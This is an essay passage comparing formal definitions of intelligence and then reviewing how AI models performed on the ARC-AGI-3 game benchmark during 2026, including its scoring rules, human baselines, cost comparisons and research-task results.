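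As a fallback, Yudkowsky proposed a partial ordering. If two agents have the same resources, the one that does better is more intelligent. If the one that does better also has more resources, we may not be able to say which is more intelligent.

Direct contests between agents don't always remove the need for a formula, because their results can be circular. In a contest, two agents with opposing goals enter the same world, and the one that gets its way is the stronger optimizer. One trading program might beat a second by undercutting it, the second might beat a third by waiting, and the third might beat the first by bluffing. Giving each program a single score could not then match all three results. Testing every program against the same range of opponents would produce scores, but someone would have to decide how much each opponent counts. Legg and Hutter tried to solve this weighting problem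 with K.

### Learning from little

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring success at tasks at all, because developers can "buy" skill. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can make a system as good as they like at a given task without making it any better at new ones. He therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. In simplified form:

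intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that practice doesn't reveal. It is 0 if a method that handles the practice problems also handles the test, and close to 1 if the test requires an almost entirely new method. Built-in knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much it gained during practice. The full formula also weights tasks by their importance and averages over different courses of training.

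Suppose two programs learn a new card game equally well, with a skill of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first started with 0.1 of relevant knowledge and needed 0.2 of practice, so it scores (1 × 0.6)/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second started with 0.5 of relevant knowledge and needed 0.7 of practice, so it scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The first is therefore four times as intelligent by this measure. If the test had contained only situations from practice, both programs would have scored 0 because the generalization difficulty would have been 0.

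Chollet uses this idea to explain why skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and whatever let them learn chess would probably let them learn many other things. A chess program may not have learned anything. Chollet thinks people who see intelligence in such a program confuse a process with its product, since the intelligence was in the programmers' work.

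Of the three measures, learning efficiency is closest to puzzle-solving ability, and it requires little of the persistence needed to achieve goals. A system could learn skills very efficiently and then do nothing useful with them.

Chollet's measure is also hard to apply. He defines these quantities using the lengths of programs, so their exact values, like K, cannot be calculated. Even a rough estimate of relevant experience is difficult for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, because the developers may not know whether the training data included a similar problem. To make the measure practical, Chollet designed puzzles that assume only basic knowledge people are thought to be born with. This makes comparisons with people fairer, but it ties the measure to humans. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the measure also counts information but not computation, so it sets no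 limit on how long a system may search before answering.

### Cadets, rulers, bacteria and repeated attempts

The measures often disagree about the agents in the earlier cases:

| Agent | Average over environments | Bits, divided by resources | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent cadet with modest test scores | Gains wherever persistence pays | Loses if success takes more hours | Loses if learning takes more practice |
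| Ruler | Gets no credit for the office | Many bits, but vast resources | Unknown without a new task |
| Natural selection | Low, because it learns slowly | Many bits, but vast resources | Low, because it needs so many trials |
| Model that retries | High if failed attempts are free | Gains little from each extra attempt | Gains nothing if it doesn't learn from failures |

Two cadets might earn the same grades, one easily and the other through long nights of study. A measure that divides performance by resources gives the second cadet a lower score, since twice the hours for the same grade halves it. Chollet's formula also favours the cadet who needed less practice. Legg and Hutter's formula is more favourable to persistence, because in some environments early attempts fail and later ones succeed.

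But their formula uses a reward set by the environment, so an able cadet who drops out because they don't care about graduating scores the same as one who can't do the work. Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences, so a cadet who leaves for a job they like better counts as successful. It can therefore distinguish weakness of will from a change of mind, at least if someone can find out what the cadet wanted.

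A dictator who orders a dam achieves many bits, because very few arrangements of that much concrete would hold back a river. Dividing by resources is supposed to correct for the large number of workers, but their obedience is the hardest resource to measure. It should count as a resource if the dictator inherited it, but if he or she won it by judging rivals and allies well, counting it would penalise the skill the measure should detect. Chollet's measure would require watching a ruler learn something unfamiliar, such as how to win support in a foreign country, and there are few historical examples of this.

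Natural selection led Yudkowsky to keep some correction for resources, however rough. He estimates that it has had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and argues that human engineers with the same opportunities would produce far better designs. Yet selection does far better than chance. With 10⁴⁴ random guesses, a searcher could expect to reach about 146 bits, enough to find one particular string of 73 DNA letters, while the DNA of *E. coli* has more than four million. Many different sequences would work, but guessing whole genomes would still have failed. Because selection keeps what works, it scores well above a blind guesser on all three measures, though low compared with a person.

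The same arithmetic shows how little of a language model's success comes from repetition. Suppose one in 2^1,000 random strings of text would repair a bug, and one in 100 of a model's attempts works. A repair is then worth 1,000 bits. About 100 attempts supply log₂(100), or 6.6, of those bits, and the model's skill supplies the other 993. Each additional bit from repetition takes twice as many attempts, so for a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, repetition would have to supply about 20 bits.

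Whether those attempts count against the model depends on where it makes them. If it can run the tests in private and submit only the version that passes, Legg and Hutter's formula gives it full credit, just as it would if the model had thought for a long time. If each failure loses a customer, the model's reward falls. Scores based on action efficiency, such as those of ARC-AGI-3, also penalize attempts made in the environment. Under Chollet's formula, a model that starts afresh each time acquires no skill from its failures, and much of the skill it already has may come from training on similar code.

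### Losing one's legs

An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals in most places, but hardly anyone would call it less intelligent. Some people conclude that the ability to achieve goals is better called *competence*. Intelligence would then be one of several things that contribute to competence, along with limbs, senses, speed and stored knowledge. Likewise, a company can do far more than any one person, partly because it has thousands of hands and can act in many places at once, so its greater competence doesn't prove that it is more intelligent than its staff.

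The argument works against the one-sentence definition but not against Legg and Hutter's formula. As Ngo noted, the formula counts the body as part of the environment, so it averages over environments in which the agent's signals move legs, wheels or nothing. An agent that loses its legs is the same agent in a different environment. Muehlhauser's ten billion dollars are also outside the agent, so the formula doesn't have to divide by resources to account for them. The drawback is that the formula describes a decision-maker with no fixed body, so nobody can use it to test a cadet.

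It is harder to say whether memory and speed of thought are part of intelligence or merely support it, and the example of the legs doesn't show which. Someone who can no longer hold a sentence in mind may reason as well as ever from one step to the next, yet most people would say that their intelligence has suffered, and IQ tests include memory tasks.

One narrower proposal, similar to Chollet's view, uses "intelligence" only for the process by which an agent builds and updates its understanding. This makes effective but unintelligent agents easy to imagine, because an agent that already has the right habits would need no intelligence to be competent in surroundings that never change. The digger wasp comes close to being such an agent as long as nobody moves its prey, and so does a racegoer making the same kind of forecast for the thousandth time.

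Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A machine that forecast everything and never acted would have only the first ability, and a ruler who acts on advisers' forecasts may have mostly the second. Since an agent can be strong in one and weak in the other, someone comparing two agents would still want to measure each ability separately.

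### Can one number be enough?

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues returned to human tests in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure progress towards this in ten equally weighted broad categories, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and visual processing, taken from the leading theory of human test scores.

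People can actually carry out the tests, which is the measure's great advantage. But weighting the categories equally is a choice, and an average can hide a crippling weakness. A system with full marks in nine categories and none for storing new memories would score 90%, even though it would each day forget everything it learned at work. The categories also cover what a system can do when tested, but not whether it would keep pursuing a goal for a month. Legg and Hutter had objected to an earlier plan to judge machines by human intelligence tests, partly because anyone who adds tests to fill the gaps has to decide which ones belong.

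Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suspect that any such decision would be arbitrary. They accept a goal-based definition much like Legg and Hutter's, but see no natural way to divide and weigh the many possible goals and environments. They argue that for any model that yields a precise score, an equally plausible model yields a very different one.

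The weights given to different abilities can change which system ranks higher. In a hypothetical example, system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in vision, while system B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, both average 55. A leads by 62 to 54 if mathematics counts for 60%, and B leads by 56 to 48 if vision counts for 60%.

People have tolerated this problem in IQ tests because humans who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, so changing the weights usually has little effect on who scores higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that doesn't follow this pattern and combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They therefore reject the common inferences that an AI system with an excellent IQ score must have broad abilities and that one that makes a ridiculous mistake must lack them. An image classifier may confuse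 a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that human abilities are narrower than people like to think. Human plans fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space, and people can't sense electric fields in water. On this view, judging a chess program by its inability to drive is a little like a dolphin judging people by their echolocation. The comparison is a fair warning about human bias, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a chess program is much narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard.

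This last concession suggests that some systems can be ranked without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, much as in Yudkowsky's partial ordering. But this works only for a limited list of tasks, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way over all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice forever and gives the second nothing, and another does the opposite. Even the comparison between a person and a chess program therefore depends on leaving out environments that nobody cares about.

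## AI models on ARC-AGI-3: useful work and unfamiliar games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems cope with unfamiliar environments, using simple video games that ordinary people can learn in a few minutes. François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026. By then the leading AI models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person a whole working day, yet none of them scored even 1% on the games. By November several models scored above 97%. In the spring, the models looked like a clear case of effective but unintelligent agents. The autumn results make it possible to test the opposite claim, that good puzzle-solvers must achieve their goals.

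### Games without instructions

The two earlier versions of the test used still pictures. An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, if the largest shape turns red in every pair, the solver should turn the largest shape in the new grid red. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires more steps of reasoning.

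In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do. An AI model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. The player has to find out by trying things, then use what they learn in later levels, which combine more rules. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide.

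The foundation published 25 of its 135 games and kept the other 110 secret. It uses 55 of the secret games to test commercial models and the rest for a competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so training a model on the public set is less useful.

The designers also checked that luck would not be enough, using much the same method as Gode and Sunder did with their random traders. They had a program choose moves at random, and required that it beat no level after the first in runs of up to a million moves. They also estimated how often random play would complete a level, and aimed for no more than once in 10,000 attempts. First levels can be easier because they serve as tutorials, and random play beats the first level of one game once in 355 attempts. But random play gets no further, so luck can't explain progress past the first level.

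### The human baseline and the scoring formula

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but most attempts fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players completed one of these games, but only 2 of 14 completed another.

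The score measures *action efficiency*, or how few moves an agent needs to complete an unfamiliar game, compared with people. For each level the agent completes, the formula is:

level score = (human moves / agent's moves)²

The number of human moves is the median among the people who completed that level. If the median is 10 moves and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. The designers squared the ratio to penalise agents that blindly try one option after another. An agent that needs fewer moves than the median person gets a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level in the same game, but its score for the whole game cannot exceed 100%.

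Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. An agent that completes the first three levels in as many moves as people take and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many moves, it would score 10%.

To save money, official testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The agent that needs 100 moves instead of 10 would therefore score nothing, and the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move without lowering its score.

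The forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its methods to produce a striking result. The complaint is partly fair, because choosing games that people had already solved guarantees people a decent result, and the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. A typical person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48% on the public games, which is still far above the AI result.

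### Twelve-hour tasks and a score below 1%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% when the test came out, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. At first, the foundation compared models with the second-best person on each game. In April it switched to the median person, and Opus 4.6's score became 0.50%. If every game had five levels, a model could get that score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in about four of the 55 games.

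The same model did well at software engineering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model should complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would take, and models usually work several times faster. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

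Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR's estimate of *h* for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply a β of about 0.6. The model should therefore complete a four-hour task about 66% of the time, and a task of around 1 hour 10 minutes 80% of the time.

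The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain. METR first put it at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its calculations. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has made public, although Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR also has few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* lists 31 that should take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. If METR overestimated the length of the others, the time horizon is too high. Its attempts to correct for such errors mostly give seven to eight hours.

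Opus 4.6 could do some long tasks, however. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least once in six attempts, but only four every time. It reached its goal fairly reliably on tasks of about an hour and much less reliably on tasks of a day.

These tasks are also easier to get right than most professional work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scoring considers the quality of the whole result instead of automatic tests alone.

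*ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation for why models can be so useful and yet so bad at the games. The foundation argues that current models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Programming meets both conditions, because the internet contains an enormous amount of code to learn from and code can be checked by running it. The foundation designed its games not to resemble existing ones, so that prior knowledge would be of little use. It concluded that models' ability to reason depends on their knowledge, and considered this very strange because human reasoning does not.

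This exaggerates the difference, because the Berlin students also relied on knowledge to run their simulated shirt factory. But people completed the games without special knowledge, which the models could not do in the spring.

Opus 4.6 therefore resembled the racegoers whose skill did not carry over to unfamiliar situations, though its skill covered far more ground. METR chooses tasks that don't split into independent pieces, such as repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault. A person doing this has to keep solving new problems. Opus 4.6 could also solve new problems, rather than simply repeat what it had learned, in a field it knew well, but it could solve hardly any in the games.

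### Wrong theories

The next two models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models playing and the reasoning behind their moves. AI tools did the first analysis and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what a key did but not how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way round and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket and another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

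Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. They compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, usually because something on the screen looked similar. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Its knowledge of Breakout made it play worse, because it wasted moves on actions that would make sense only in Breakout.

A model could complete a level with a wrong theory of the game, and completing it did not always help with the next one. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake happened to do no harm there. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

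The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In a game based on reflections, it identified that movements were mirrored, then went back to generating guesses such as Tetris or Pong. Both models were persistent and had plenty of ideas, but they couldn't tell which idea was right.

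The models could at least make sense of the screen. Researchers at Duke University wrote software that let Opus 4.6 run code to search the record of its own earlier moves. This raised its score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but it still scored 0% on another. The foundation excludes such software from its official results because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the programmers'. But the software may have helped partly by giving the model a better memory, and people can already rely on their own memory when they take the test.

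### Keeping the model's reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. They found that the official test setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out what they meant again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves.

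OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out setups designed for the test but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer.

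The finding makes the spring scores harder to interpret. A person who forgot all their thoughts after each move would probably also fail to carry lessons from one level to the next. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, still scored below the average tester with its reasoning kept. But Opus 4.6 is a weaker example of an effective but unintelligent agent than it first appeared, because its poor results on novel puzzles under the official conditions don't establish how well it could have done.

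### GPT-6 Astra beats the human baseline

Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.2% on 24 July. About six weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the foundation tested in two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves its reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting, including these four:

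| Reasoning setting | Score, notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, notes only | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

When Astra had only its notes, it did far better if it reasoned more before each move. When the setup preserved its reasoning, the reasoning setting made little difference to the score, and the highest setting was also the cheapest. At that setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

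Astra could turn what it observed into a plan, which the spring models had failed to do. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. One single-line note listed, in order, three changes to make to the lengths of two mechanisms. In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run code, and Astra built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened.

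The foundation had expected models to need many more moves than people even after learning to finish the games. This was true of programs that search blindly, but the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all released in November.

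Some of this improvement could come from practice on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests. Those tests represent colours as numbers, and when Google's Gemini 3 took one, it correctly wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number meant green. A developer could likewise have a model invent and play huge numbers of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. But the secret games are meant to differ from the public ones, and the foundation regards Astra's result as real progress in handling new problems. It doesn't consider Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The leading models of November are not bad at unfamiliar puzzles, whether or not Opus 4.6 was.

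### High scores on one puzzle test and low scores on another

Models that do about equally well on the still puzzles can differ enormously on the games:

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
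| Grok 4.7 | September | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored about two percentage points apart on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 scored higher than Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but far lower on ARC-AGI-3.

The size of these gaps depends partly on the scoring. ARC-AGI-2 gives credit for each right answer, while ARC-AGI-3 gives only a quarter of the credit for a level if a model uses twice as many moves as people. The test setup also lowered GPT-5.6's score because it didn't preserve the model's reasoning. But even with its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

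Models' scores on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles and ARC-AGI-3's games are related. In the foundation's 2026 results, no model below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 scored much above 10% on ARC-AGI-3, and every model above 30% on ARC-AGI-3 scored at least 83% on ARC-AGI-2. This resembles the link between test scores and pay in Norway and Finland. Skill at finding a rule in given examples seems to be necessary for the games, or to develop alongside something that is, but it isn't sufficient.

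A static puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, whereas a game player has to decide what to try, remember the result and work out what the goal is. Psychologists drew a similar distinction between test problems and simulated factories. So whether a model is good at novel puzzles may depend on the test, and an agent that counts as effective but unintelligent on one puzzle test may not on another. The games are also closer to goal achievement than matrix problems are, because the player has to act to bring about an outcome.

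### Fewer moves but a higher cost

Astra's efficiency depends on what we count. At its maximum setting with reasoning preserved, running it on the 55 games cost $17,332, or about $315 each. The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Excluding those completion payments, Astra cost about 25 times as much per game.

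The comparison is a little unfair to Astra because people often failed. If testers complete 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each game completed by a person costs about $35 including the bonus, and each one completed by Astra costs about nine times as much.

ARC Prize also calculated that people would cost 0.067 cents per game if the only expense were electricity for their brains. By that measure, Astra would be nearly half a million times as expensive. This is the least fair of the three comparisons, because the price of running Astra covers much more than electricity.

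Astra therefore ranks above people on the number of moves but below them on cost. Moves matter more where a wrong one could destroy something, as with a robot in a laboratory. Where mistakes do no harm, someone choosing between Astra and a person might care only about the price. The foundation chose moves because it can count them the same way for people and machines, and because a player who needs few of them has learned quickly. But its score leaves out the experience a model gained in training, which Chollet's formula for intelligence would include.

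### From games to research tasks

In autumn 2026, near-perfect play in unfamiliar games did not guarantee that an agent would achieve its goals even half the time in ordinary research work. By October, OpenAI had released two models that scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do the company's own research work. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

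This counts against the claim that good puzzle-solvers must reach their goals, but less strongly than the two percentages suggest. Some untrained people can finish the games in less than ten minutes, while the research tasks take trained specialists hours. Most of the people who completed the games in San Francisco would probably complete none of the research tasks. They would fail for lack of knowledge rather than intelligence, and some of the agents' failures may have the same cause. The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers chose to hand over. They may have kept back those they expected agents to fail.

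Differences between kinds of research task are more informative, because the agents' general puzzle-solving ability should help with all of them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. Task difficulty must explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that an agent's success still depends heavily on the kind of work.

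Changes over time support the same conclusion. Between March and October, OpenAI's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from below 1% to nearly 100%, while its agents' success rate on research tasks doubled. The two scales are not comparable, and part of the rise on the games came from a better test setup. Still, OpenAI's agents were already completing nearly a quarter of the research tasks when its models could hardly play the games, and they had not mastered those tasks by the time its models had mastered the games.

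Agents also needed human help on longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. The company's researchers still chose what to work on and judged which results were worth pursuing. The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game also has to work out the goal, but there is only one correct goal, and the game ends when the player reaches it.
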